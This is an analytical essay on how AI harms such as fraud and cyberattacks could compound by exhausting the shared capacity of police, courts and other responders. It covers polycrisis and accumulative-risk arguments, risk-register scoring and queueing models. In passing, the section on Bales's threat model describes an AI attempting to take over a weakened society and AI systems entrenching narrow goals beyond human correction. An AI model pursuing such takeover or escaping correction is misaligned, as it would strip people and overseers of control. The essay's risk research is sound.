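# Modelling AI harms that interact by using up society's capacity to respond

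## The claim that AI harms use up a shared capacity to respond

Artificial intelligence can do harm in several ways at once. It helps scammers imitate a relative's voice and intruders break into company networks, and it may put people out of work. Most research studies these harms separately. Some researchers, several of them philosophers, think this overlooks the fact that the same police, courts, regulators and repair crews have to deal with all of them, and that time spent on one harm can't be spent on another. If they are right, several AI harms together could do more damage than anyone would expect from studying each alone.

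In Britain, for example, the Serious Fraud Office's *Report Fraud* says that victims of fraud and cyber crime have had a single national reporting platform, run by the City of London Police, since 4 December 2025. City of London Police's *Report Fraud launches* (2026) says the two together make up around half of all offences in the UK. Reports of a cloned-voice scam and of a computer break-in planned with an AI model's help therefore go to the same contact centre.

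Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff there can deal properly with 1,000 reports a day, and that they receive 700 about fraud and 200 about break-ins. Fraud and break-ins are each a *stressor*, a continuing or repeated pressure that does harm or demands a response. The 1,000 is the service's *absorptive capacity*, which is how much disturbance an institution or a whole society can take while still doing its essential work. The staff time for the remaining 100 reports is *slack*, also called a buffer, which in other settings may consist of money, stock or public trust. Then a new voice-cloning tool spreads, and fraud reports jump to 1,000 a day for two weeks. This sudden, time-limited rise in a stressor is a *shock*. The service now gets 1,200 reports a day, so 200 a day go unread, and after two weeks 2,800 are waiting. When fraud falls back to its old level, the staff clear the backlog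 at 100 a day, which takes another four weeks. While there is a backlog, a firm with an intruder in its network waits longer for help and may lose more data. A causal link like this, in which fraud changes the harm that break-ins do, is a *coupling*.

If the service had started with room for 1,300 reports a day, the same shock would not have affected the hacked firm. So the coupling depends on how much spare capacity the service has when the shock comes. The coupling could also be beneficial, because a single investigation may reduce both the swindles and the break-ins if one gang is behind them.

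It is hard to tell from public figures how close real offices are to this condition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Report Fraud Promises to Streamline Fight Against Economic Crime* notes that victims widely criticised Action Fraud, the service that Report Fraud replaced, for slow responses and for failing to investigate. Such problems could equally result from a lack of spare capacity or from bad management. In the United States, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) receives a few thousand complaints a day. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports that 22,364 of the 2025 complaints involved AI, with losses of $893 million out of nearly $21 billion. That is about 60 complaints a day and 4% of the money lost. The true share is presumably higher, because victims cannot always recognise a cloned voice, but AI accounts for a small part of IC3's load in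 the reported figures.

### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

The general idea is older than its application to AI. "Polycrisis" refers to crises in several systems that worsen one another, so that their combined harm differs from, and usually exceeds, the harm they would have done separately. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) summarises the version that Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues developed. They separate slow-moving stresses, such as growing inequality, from the triggers that push a stressed system into crisis. They also draw domino diagrams, which follow causes forward in time, and feedback diagrams, which show where an effect strengthens its own cause. Their stresses and triggers correspond roughly to stressors and shocks.

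Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applied the idea to artificial intelligence. Bales defines a threat model as a systematic look at particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe, and catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or permanent dictatorship. In this model, first, AI will do harm in several distinct ways. Second, these harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. With H as harm and A and B as two sources of it, H(A and B) is much greater than H(A) + H(B). Third, the total harm, including these interactions, will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe.

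The argument depends on a picture of the coming decades that Bales assumes but does not defend. In this picture, power stays spread over many people, governments and companies, while AI grows more capable and comes into use almost everywhere. Change is fast, but slow enough for humans with AI tools and nimbler institutions to engage with. No AI agent has boundless aims, like the machine in the thought experiment that conquers the world to make paperclips. These assumptions exclude the most discussed danger, a takeover by a power-seeking AI, from the starting position, so the argument has to rest on more ordinary harms.

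Bales describes seven AI harms: cyberattacks, surveillance (including the inference of private facts), disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages and unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. He admits that the count is partly a matter of convenience, since disinformation on Monday and disinformation on Tuesday could be counted as separate harms. This matters for modelling because whether the total harm exceeds the sum of the individual harms depends on how they are divided.

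Bales argues that if some AI harms weaken society's general ability to respond to challenges, they can worsen any other harm that calls for a response. He describes four ways this could happen. One could instead argue for interaction pair by pair. For example, cyberattacks might leak the knowledge that people need to build weapons, and the alienation that inequality causes might make disinformation easier to believe. But seven harms make 21 pairs, and each pair would need its own evidence.

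The first is a broken social contract. Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Rising inequality pushes more people to seek a place in the elite. Those who fail to get one turn against the system and find support among the alienated, and the resulting conflict weakens the state. The second is exhaustion. Responding to AI-enabled attacks uses money and staff that are then unavailable for other problems, and frequent disasters can also wear people down until they no longer make good use of the resources they have. The third is inaction by elites, who can pay to avoid many harms. An accident that shuts a public hospital matters less to someone who can use a private one, so the people with the most power to act may have the least reason to. The last is a degraded information environment, in which false beliefs and distrust keep a society from agreeing on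 what its problems are.

A model has to treat these separately because they affect capacity in different ways. Exhaustion uses up capacity temporarily. In the simplest case, capacity returns when demand falls, as with the backlog in the fraud office. Social conflict and distrust damage the capacity itself, so it stays low after the pressure has eased. Inaction by elites leaves capacity intact but unused, so more staff would not solve the problem.

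The step from weakened capacity to greater harm also has a gap. Losing capacity makes other harms worse only if the response to them needed the part that was lost. A health service with many empty beds can lose some of them and treat everyone as before. Bales says that lower capacity would "plausibly" leave society less able to deal with other harms. This is reasonable, but how far it holds depends on how much spare capacity society has, which he does not estimate.

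Bales's evidence is strongest for the claim that capacity can be exhausted. During the Covid pandemic, the British health system had little spare capacity at the peaks, and the disease absorbed much of the attention of government and science. This shows that a rich country's capacity to respond can run short. But Covid was one very large shock, not an AI harm or a combination of several moderate harms. Bales is cautious about the information environment, and writes in his notes that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results as of early 2025.

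Harms might also feed back on themselves. Disinformation could disrupt society and so raise unemployment. That could increase alienation, which could make people more open to disinformation. The importance of such a loop depends, as Bales notes, on how quickly the intensification fades from one round to the next. If each round adds half as much harm as the one before, the total approaches twice the harm of the first round. If each adds 90% as much, the total approaches ten times the first round, and if the rounds do not fade at all, it grows without limit. Nobody has measured how much harm carries over from one round to the next for any loop on Bales's list.

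For the last step, Bales sketches three paths from interacting harms to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gather extreme power and keep it. Society could hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow interests or crude targets, and then be unable to take those decisions back. Or an AI could try to take over a society already too disorganised to notice or resist, which would require a less capable AI than taking over a healthy one. Some of these paths break the opening assumptions, which Bales allows because the assumptions only have to hold at the start. He also words the claim weakly enough that it can be true even if the catastrophe would have happened without any interaction, so a catastrophe would not by itself be evidence that the harms interacted.

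### Slow erosion and the single decisive event

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, reaches a similar view through the debate about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity cannot recover. She says most of that debate rests on a *decisive* hypothesis, in which the danger comes from abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by a superintelligent machine. She contrasts this with an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this process to the way individually minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a major effect.

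Kasirzadeh describes the process in four stages, which she takes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system act on one another. It begins with a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. The disturbance then propagates through a network, as when a trading error sets off automated responses across a market. In the third stage it cascades: a failed component overloads its neighbours, or an error returns to its source and grows on each pass. The fourth is a catastrophic transition, when the system crosses a threshold and changes its state altogether. (Such a threshold is a tipping point, and the system does not return when the pressure eases slightly.)

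The decisive and accumulative hypotheses both fit this scheme. In the decisive case, one superintelligence is the source, it reaches nearly every system, and nothing checks its acceleration. In the accumulative case, many AI systems disturb particular clusters of institutions, and the disturbances combine and strengthen one another, though some local recoveries may occur. She claims that the system's capacity to correct itself shrinks as the damage accumulates, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability than to fade.

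Kasirzadeh illustrates the claim with a story set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Years of all five have weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, old disinformation hampers efforts to restore order, governments busy with crises at home cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Her hypothesis is that a weakened society could fall to a *modest* disturbance, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The reader therefore cannot tell how much the earlier harms contributed to the collapse.

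Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and that Covid showed how fast a regional crisis becomes global. Covid does show that crises spread, but it provides little evidence that they are irreversible, since most of what it interrupted resumed. The second objection is that so many small effects are impossible to track. Kasirzadeh regards this complexity as a reason to build monitoring and computer simulations, but this programme of work has yet to produce a result.

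A comment by Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics uses an example from banking to explain why this capacity could erode unnoticed. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. For a long time this caused no failures, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there was no push for stricter rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that a shock could spread. If AI harms behave this way, counting disasters will not reveal the danger in time, and someone has to measure the remaining capacity directly.

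Two related ideas are easy to confuse with this one. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow loss of human influence. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on human work and thought. As AI replaces these, the institutions may drift away from human interests. Because economic power shapes politics and culture, drift in one can worsen drift in the others. This could happen without any collapse, while the economy grows and no office is overloaded, so a model of response capacity would not capture it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) also uses the word "accumulative", but for risks that build up through people's repeated everyday dealings with AI.

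### Three claims that need separate evidence

Bales sets out to show only that catastrophe by polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve further study. He says outright that he has not shown that it is likely, or even that it calls for countermeasures. He also deliberately leaves out interactions that would reduce harm, because he wants to examine the cases where things go badly. He mentions that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, that AI in government might increase the state's capacity, and that AI might help those who defend computer systems more than those who attack them. Leaving these out is reasonable for his purpose, but it means that his paper cannot show whether AI harms amplify each other on balance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related complaint about Kasirzadeh and about Kulveit and colleagues,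 saying that their feedback loops only reinforce the danger while society hardly resists or adapts.

Neither argument includes a measured threshold. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on crossing one, but she leaves its value to later work. Bales does not say how much capacity a society would have to lose.

Bales answers the charge that this is speculation by comparing it to NASA's mission planning. When NASA engineers consider how a mission could go wrong, they look for failures plausible enough to explore or guard against, without trying to prove that those failures will happen. A threat model of AI can serve the same purpose without being a forecast. This answers anyone who would dismiss the idea because it has no probability attached. It is less help to an official with a fixed budget who must choose between more fraud investigators and more software repair crews. Beyond a list of possible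 failures, that official needs at least a rough idea of which harms interact and how strongly.

It helps to take the argument apart into three claims, because evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

1. *Harms interact.* Two stressors together do more harm, or less, than the sum of what each would do alone. This can be true without any loss of capacity, as when a cyberattack leaks the recipe for a weapon.
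2. *Capacity erodes.* Responding to some harms, or suffering them, leaves institutions with less ability to deal with others. This can be true without any interaction showing up yet, as with the banks whose reserves were shrinking while they still borrowed from each other.
3. *The result is catastrophic or irreversible.* The first two claims can both hold while this one fails. A fraud office with a backlog of four weeks has suffered erosion and interaction, and in the fifth week it is back to normal.

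The third claim is by far the hardest to support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that cyber incidents, economic shocks and infrastructure failures all happen without advanced AI, and that anyone who infers a permanent catastrophe from them must also explain how they would cause extinction, or a lasting loss of civilisation or human agency, despite the remaining routes to recovery. It also warns against assuming the first claim. Interactions may spread damage or contain it, so analysts have to estimate each loss within the interacting system rather than take it from a study of that harm alone. An ordinary risk register doesn't include such estimates because it scores each risk separately.

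Three fields have long studied similar problems. Ecologists study lakes and reefs under several pressures at once, such as warming and pollution, and have had to work out the joint effect to expect if the pressures do not interact. They also study ecosystems that change state abruptly. Disaster researchers study hazards that arrive together, and what happens to hospitals, emergency services and repair crews when demand exceeds their capacity. Economists of systemic risk study how one bank's failure brings down others, and how large a buffer prevents this. Vredenburgh treats financial crises as the model case of accumulative risk and suggests borrowing the stress test, in which a central bank estimates how a sudden shock would affect banks' holdings. None of these methods applies directly to AI harms. Ecologists can test warming and pollution separately and together in tanks, but researchers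 cannot run such experiments on a country's police and courts. The spare hours of police and courts are also harder to measure than a bank's capital, which supervisors can read from its balance sheet.

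## When separate risks can be added up, and when they cannot

Governments and companies usually track the dangers they face in a risk register, a list that scores each risk separately for likelihood and impact. Such a list sometimes understates the total risk, as it would if AI harms amplified each other, but a connection between risks does not by itself make the list wrong.

### How officials score a register

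Britain publishes its national risk register and much of the scoring method. The register is the public version of a classified assessment, and the current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. It has 87 standalone risks and 8 "linked scenarios", according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The linked scenarios appear to be different versions of the same risk, such as river and coastal flooding, not combinations of different risks.

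Each risk's owner, usually a government department, writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that is still plausible. The owner then estimates the chance that it will happen at least once in the next five years for accidents and natural events, or two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. The estimate falls into one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, describes scoring impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, economic damage and essential services. Officials combine these scores into one number, and experts from inside and outside government challenge the result. The 2026 register gives the pandemic scenario, in which up to half the population falls ill, an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4, meaning a chance of 5–25%.

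These scores include damage to responders. The security dimension covers harm to police forces and the criminal justice system, and the 2026 edition adds serious disruption of that system as a separate risk. But the 2023 method has no step that adjusts the scores of other risks for this damage. If riots overloaded the courts, that would raise the score for riots but not the score for fraud.

AI risk lists are shorter and contain different information. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) names four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. In a sample framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the developer also reviews a wider range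 of dangers, including the concentration of power and threats to infrastructure. Chin (2025) points out in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI companies' safety frameworks generally rely on tests of what a model can do. Such a test can show that a model would help an intruder, but it gives neither the yearly chance of a break-in nor its cost, so these lists contain no figures to add up.

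### The conditions for adding

Suppose that each entry did contain an expected loss, which is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Let L₁ be the loss from the first risk, L₂ the loss from the second, and so on, and let E stand for the expected value. Then

E[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[Lₙ].

Expected losses can be added whether or not the risks are independent, so correlation alone cannot make the sum wrong. This property is called linearity of expectation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets out the conditions for adding them. The losses must be in the same units, cover the same period, and be counted only once. Each expected loss must also be estimated with the other risks present, so that it includes their effects on that risk.

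The British register does not meet these conditions, and it does not add up its scores. One obstacle is that the likelihood scores cover different periods, five years for a flood and two years for a terrorist attack. If the yearly chance is constant, a 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, while a 10% chance over two years is about 5.1% a year. A flood and a terrorist attack can therefore have the same likelihood score although the attack is more than twice as likely in any given year.

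The impact scale is also logarithmic. In the 2020 edition, a loss of £100 million to £1 billion was typical of the middle level, and £1 billion to £10 billion of the next one up, so adding the scores of two disasters doesn't give their combined impact. A worst-case scenario also leaves out the milder and more frequent versions of the same event. Adding risks together could also count the same harm twice. The 2026 guide warns that a national power cut could bring down water supplies, and the register has a separate entry for loss of drinking water, so both entries might include the water lost because of a power cut.

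Probabilities do not add up in the same way as expected losses. If two disasters each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 20% if they never coincide, 19% if they are independent and 10% if they always coincide. The probability of catastrophe therefore has to be calculated separately from the sum of expected losses.

### Two harms in the same year

An invented example shows when correlation between two risks affects their expected cost. In any year there is a 10% chance of a wave of break-ins into company networks and a 10% chance of a wave of cloned-voice fraud. Each wave costs £10 million when it comes alone. The table gives the expected yearly total, in millions of pounds, for three patterns of timing and three possible costs of having both waves at once.

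| Timing of the two harms | Chance of both in a year | Expected total if both cost 20 | Expected total if both cost 40 | Expected total if both cost 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same year | 0% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent | 1% | 2 | 2.2 | 1.95 |
| Always in the same year | 10% | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |

Suppose two harms each have a 10% chance of happening, and each causes 10 units of damage alone, or 20 if both happen. If they are independent, there is an 18% chance of exactly one and a 1% chance of both, so the expected damage is 0.18 × 10 + 0.01 × 20 = 2. If they always coincide, the expected damage is still 0.10 × 20 = 2.

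In that column the average loss stays the same, but the chance of losing 20 in one year rises from 1% if the harms are independent to 10% if they always coincide. Correlation makes extreme totals more likely, which statisticians call fattening the tail of the distribution. An insurer with many such risks in different countries may be content with the average. A response office that can absorb a loss of up to 15 in a year cannot rely on it, because correlation means the office is overwhelmed once a decade instead of once a century. A register that lists the two harms separately does not show this, even if both entries are correct.

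The next column adds a coupling, in which the break-ins make the fraud more damaging, or vice versa, so that the two together cause a loss of 40 instead of 20. The expected total becomes 2.2 or 4, depending on the timing. A register based on separate studies of each harm would still show 2, because it would leave out the effect of one harm on the other.

If *p* is the chance that both harms happen in the same year, and *c* is the extra cost when they do, the expected total is 2 + *cp*, so a strong interaction matters little on average if the harms rarely coincide. For the expected total to double, a coincidence would have to cost 220, or eleven times the simple sum, if the harms are independent, but only 40 if they always coincide. An argument about the average therefore needs to show that one AI harm can worsen another and also estimate how often they coincide, which takes separate methods.

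The extra cost can also be negative, as when one investigation deals with both harms. If both harms occurring together cost only 15, the register would overstate the total, and correlation between them would increase the overstatement.

### One safeguard behind several entries

Adding up the entries in a risk register can understate the total cost when two entries count on the same safeguard. This is easy to overlook because each entry is correct on its own. Suppose a wave of break-ins and a wave of fraud would each cost 10 if a specialist repair crew responds, and 20 if it doesn't. The owner of each risk writes down 10, counting on the same crew, so the register's total is 20. If both waves arrive together and the crew can attend to only one, the total is 30. If the crew divides its time and finishes neither job, the total may be 40.

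The British government deliberately prepares for consequences that many risks have in common, such as disrupted services, and keeps stockpiles and expert teams for use in any emergency. Sharing a team is much cheaper than keeping a separate one for each of the 87 risks, and it works well as long as the emergencies come one at a time. Problems arise when the entry for each risk is written as if the whole team will be available.

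There is some evidence that real entries go wrong in this way. In 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 assessment. The Academy's *Building resilience*, published in 2023, warned that impact depends on conditions on the day, such as whether hospitals are already full in a bad winter. Impact also depends on measures taken elsewhere. If schools close, for example, more staff may have to stay at home than the scenario allowed for. The Academy wanted owners to state any protective measures that their impact scores assume. The review gives examples but does not estimate how far such assumptions distorted the scores.

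### What critics found wrong with the scoring

Many complaints about registers have nothing to do with interaction. The best known are in Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which examines the mathematics of the grids on which officials plot likelihood against impact. Cox showed that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a grid can lead to decisions worse than random ones. Cox also found that the categories are a poor basis for dividing up a budget. Two people may even give opposite ratings to the same risks, because rating the severity of an uncertain outcome requires judgement.

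The economic bands in the 2020 British register illustrate two of these faults. One cell held risks with a yearly chance of 1–5% and an indicative cost of £100 million to £1 billion. The expected loss in that cell runs from £1 million to £50 million, a fiftyfold range. A 2% chance of losing £110 million belongs there, with an expected loss of £2.2 million. A 4% chance of losing £90 million has a higher expected loss, £3.6 million, but belongs one level lower on the impact scale. (Officials also weigh deaths and other harms, so this is a test of the bands and not of any actual ranking.)

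Cox's objections would hold even if no harm affected any other. Replacing the grid with careful estimates for each risk would answer most of them, but it would not solve the two-harm problem.

The Academy's review found that assessing a hazard by a single worst case can hide cumulative risk, since the hazard may have many versions with different likelihoods and effects. Some people it consulted likened assessing different risks to "comparing apples and oranges". The review called for a study across government to map how risks and response plans depend on one another, but described quantifying these dependencies as very challenging. As a more radical alternative, it proposed plotting impact against preparedness instead of likelihood. On such a chart, a risk whose response relied on an overcommitted crew could at least look worse than one with a spare crew.

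### Official attempts to add the links

The Academy reports that officials adopted many of its recommendations in the following assessment. The 2019 method estimated likelihood over a single year, while the 2023 register used periods of two and five years. Officials also moved slow, continuing problems such as climate change out of the main register, because a worst-case scenario suits them less well than it suits an event such as a flood. The register still plots likelihood against impact.

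The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of 2025 covers 26 slow-moving risks, including fraud, disinformation and the effects of AI, and maps their connections with each other and with sudden emergencies. An arrow on a map can be reinforcing, if one risk makes another worse, or diminishing, if it makes the other milder, so the maps allow for harms that partly cancel. They also include something close to a shared capacity, because a shortage of technically skilled workers leaves organisations more exposed to both cyberattacks and fraud. In one suggested workshop exercise, AI-designed ransomware multiplies attacks and firms try to hire more defenders, but too few are available.

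Each arrow on the maps has a direction and a sign, but no size. In the two-harm example, an official could learn from a reinforcing arrow that the expected total is above 2, but not whether it is 2.2 or 4. The analysis partly makes up for this by counting arrows. It finds that weakening international institutions directly affect the most other risks and vulnerabilities, and that threats from hostile states have the most connections overall, 11 of them to sudden emergencies. It uses these counts as a guide to which risks to tackle first, but they are a weak guide because one strong link can matter more than ten minor ones. The counts also depend on how the analysts divide the risks. If they had split organised crime into three entries, everything that affects it would have gained two arrows.

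The 2026 register goes a little further and requires risk owners to show how chronic risks, including AI, interact with sudden events and make them worse. This should cover cases where AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, but not, by itself, two sudden events that need the same crews. For those, the guide advises operators of essential infrastructure to consider whether their plans would work if several emergencies, such as a power cut and a water outage, happened at once.

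Another solution is to list a combination as a risk in its own right. The *Health security risk assessment* (2025) from the UKHSA, Britain's public health agency, scores likelihood and impact much as the national register does. The magazine Community Practitioner reports that the assessment's main threats include combined seasonal hazards, such as influenza and norovirus, which together strain the health service's capacity. This approach is practical where people already know from experience which harms arrive together. New Zealand has tried a more general method. The Climate Change Commission's *Summary of method for the 2026 National Climate Change Risk Assessment* includes instructions for scoring indirect risks and identifying the cascades with the worst consequences.

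The European code for AI addresses interaction between risks mainly when developers decide which risks to list. According to Chin, being "compounding or cascading" can help a risk qualify. The code's definition of risk modelling, as Chin quotes it, covers the pathways by which a single risk from a single model could come about. Neither provision requires developers to estimate how much one risk adds to the loss from another.

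Chin's own pathway models are more detailed than a list but have a similar limit. For each of six catastrophic risks, Chin traces a path from a hazard to an event to a consequence. For weapons, the hazard is a model that can help make them, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Such a chart shows where a safeguard could break the chain. Comparing two charts could also show that both rely on the same safeguard, although Chin analyses the six risks separately. Chin classes the weapons pathway as linear, with no feedback or cascade. That may accurately describe how an attack happens, but the number of deaths also depends on how full the hospitals are.

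Assessing one model at a time also misses harms that several models cause together. Suppose that ten AI models from ten companies each cause 20 more reports a day at the fraud office, which has room for 100 more. Each company would be right to say that its own model leaves the office with spare capacity, but together the models overload it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) criticises the AI Act on related grounds. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas researchers in finance look at how the parts of a system interact. The paper recommends that assessments cover harms that exceed the sum of individual harms, and failures that several models share. Its framework identifies where to look for such harms but does not measure them.

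### The case for keeping registers

Risk registers remain in use despite these criticisms partly because they make somebody responsible for each risk. The UK Government says in its resilience action plan that it plans for every risk in the national assessment through a lead department. Nobody is obviously responsible for an interaction between fraud and cyberattacks, and a warning addressed to everyone may not prompt anyone to act.

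The Civil Contingencies Secretariat (2024), the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated the assessment, explained that the common method also uses a worst case for every risk so that officials don't compare the best case for one with the worst case for another. Risk owners have to base each scenario on material such as intelligence reports, data or past events. Long records exist for floods but not for most pairs of risks, and 87 risks make 3,741 pairs and nearly 106,000 groups of three. If officials had to estimate a number for each combination, most would be guesses, and a total based on them could easily be less accurate than the simple sum.

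This is a good reason not to invent figures, but leaving interactions out is also a guess, because adding up separately estimated losses in effect assumes that every interaction is zero. When analysts know that two harms would cause a loss of 40 if they coincided, but not how often that happens, they can report that the expected total lies between 2 and 4. The range is wide, but an official can use it to decide what further evidence would be worth paying for.

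Owners could also follow the Academy's advice with little extra work, by listing next to each score the staff, equipment and money assumed to be available. Pairs of entries that list the same staff are worth studying first, and there will be far fewer than 3,741 of them. If the responses to fraud and network break-ins both rely on one contact centre, owners would next need to find out how many reports it can handle on a day when both are high.

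## Measuring spare capacity and modelling overload

To model harms that need the same responders, an analyst first has to measure how much work those responders can do and how much of that capacity is unused on a given day. Nobody can measure the spare capacity of a whole society, so the analyst starts with one institution, such as a fraud reporting centre, a court or a hospital department. It should be small enough that its staff can do one another's work. If the analyst measured a whole police force, idle traffic officers would count as spare capacity even though they couldn't take cases from an overwhelmed fraud squad.

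### Counting the work

The analyst then needs a unit of work. When some cases take far more effort than others, hours of staff time measure the workload from each harm better than the number of cases does. Suppose a fraud report takes half an hour and a network break-in takes six hours. On a day with 100 fraud reports and 20 break-ins, the break-ins make up a sixth of the cases but 120 of the 170 hours of work. To estimate these hours, someone has to time a sample of cases.

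With that unit, the analyst can measure arrivals (the work that comes in each day), throughput (the work that staff finish each day) and backlog (the work still waiting). The backlog should change each day by arrivals minus throughput. If it grows more slowly than that, some cases are leaving the backlog without a result, perhaps because victims have given up or staff have closed files early. A backlog can therefore be short because people have stopped using the office.

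An office's throughput shows its full capacity only on days when work is always waiting. If the office can do 200 hours of work a day but only 150 arrive, it will do only 150. Official figures may not be a reliable measure of capacity either. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013), a study of crowding in German hospitals, reports that, according to managers, the certified number of beds could differ significantly from the number ready for patients. The study instead used each department's highest midnight patient count during the study period as its capacity. This method makes a department that never filled up look smaller, and so busier, than it was.

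*Utilisation* is arrivals divided by capacity, and slack is the share of capacity left over. An office that receives 170 hours of work a day and can do 200 has a utilisation of 85%.

### Testing whether two harms use the same resource

Two harms can affect the same institution without competing for its resources. The quickest way to check is to look at the staff roster. If one team handles only fraud, another handles only break-ins, and neither covers for the other, a surge in fraud cannot delay the response to break-ins by using up staff time. The model should then leave out this form of coupling. The two harms may still affect each other in another way, for instance if intruders steal personal details that scammers then use.

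If the roster shows shared staff, the analyst can check whether victims of break-ins wait longer when fraud jumps for a reason unrelated to break-ins, such as the release of a new voice-cloning tool. Comparing the office with a similar one that had no jump in fraud helps to rule out other causes, such as a flu outbreak among the staff. The result also depends on how busy the office was, so finding no delay in a quiet month doesn't rule out delays in a busy one.

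Overspending one budget, such as fraud, can reduce another, such as cyber, only if the rules let managers move money between them. Trust cannot be measured from rosters or budgets, but surveys can show whether people who got a poor response to one harm stop reporting other harms.

### Absorbing a shock and adapting to it

These measurements describe an institution at one point in time, but institutions also change how they work. *Resilience* (Béné 2012), a critical review of the concept for development agencies, separates absorptive capacity from *adaptive capacity*, the ability to adjust so that later shocks do less harm. A third kind, *transformative capacity*, is the ability to change the whole system. A fraud centre that works overtime to clear a backlog is using absorptive capacity. If it writes software to group reports about the same gang, it is using adaptive capacity, and it may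 have to take investigators off current cases to do so. In a model, absorptive capacity is a level, and adaptive capacity determines how fast that level rises or the workload falls.

Béné also warns that resilience is not inherently a "pro-poor concept", so building it cannot replace reducing poverty. Similarly, an office can keep its average waiting time steady by ignoring cases with small losses, even though a small loss may be all that a poor victim had. The analyst should therefore measure who waits as well as how long they wait.

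Researchers have built many composite indices that combine statistics such as income, education and housing into one score for a place's resilience or vulnerability. Such a score would save a great deal of work if it could replace all this counting. In *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*, Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2017) checked five prominent American indices against the effects of past disasters in the south-eastern United States. Four of the five were related to property damage in the way theory predicted, three to deaths, and only two to official disaster declarations. The researchers advise policymakers to use such results carefully.

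An index can therefore be informative about one kind of loss and useless for another. The way researchers build indices also has weaknesses. *A comparative analysis of disaster risk vulnerability and resilience composite indicators* found that, on average, only 12% of the variables in an index measured action to prevent or prepare for disasters, and that only 19% of the methods tested how far the scores depended on uncertain data or on the analysts' own choices. A more basic problem for modelling overload is that a county's income and education barely change between a day when its courts are quiet and a day when they are full.

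### Why delay grows faster than demand

An analyst who knows an office's utilisation can use a standard result from queueing theory to make a first estimate of delay. Let *S* be the average time it takes to handle one case, and λ the average number of cases that arrive per unit of time. Utilisation is then ρ = λ*S*. Let *T* be the average time a case spends in the office, including waiting and handling.

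A new case finds, on average, *N* cases already there. Each of them needs *S* on average, and then the new case needs *S* as well, so

*T* = *NS* + *S*.

The number of cases in the office also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, a relation that mathematicians call Little's law. If two cases arrive a day and each stays five days, there are ten in the office at any time. So *N* = λ*T*, and substituting this into the first equation gives *T* = ρ*T* + *S*, or

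*T* = *S* / (1 − ρ).

The derivation assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that one worker handles them one at a time in order of arrival. Handling times are assumed to follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. It also assumes that nobody gives up and leaves, and that the worker neither speeds up nor tires. The formula gives a long-run average and applies only when utilisation is below 100%. Above that, the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts.

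At 85% utilisation, a case spends 6.7 service times (1/0.15) in the office. If AI-enabled fraud adds 5 percentage points, the time rises by 3.3 to 10 (1/0.10). Break-ins that add 5 points on their own have the same effect, so the two separate rises sum to 6.7. If both come together, utilisation reaches 95% and the time rises by 13.3 to 20 (1/0.05). The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, with all times in multiples of *S*.

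| Utilisation at the start | Time in the office at the start | Sum of the two separate rises | Rise when both harms come together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 88% | 8.3 | 11.9 | 41.7 |

An analyst who added the two effects would be nearly right at 50% utilisation but would miss more than two-thirds of the delay at 88%. This extra delay does not depend on a special relation between fraud and break-ins, since 10 extra points of fraud alone would lengthen the queue just as much. Most of the 85% may be ordinary work unrelated to AI, so long delays do not require much AI-related work.

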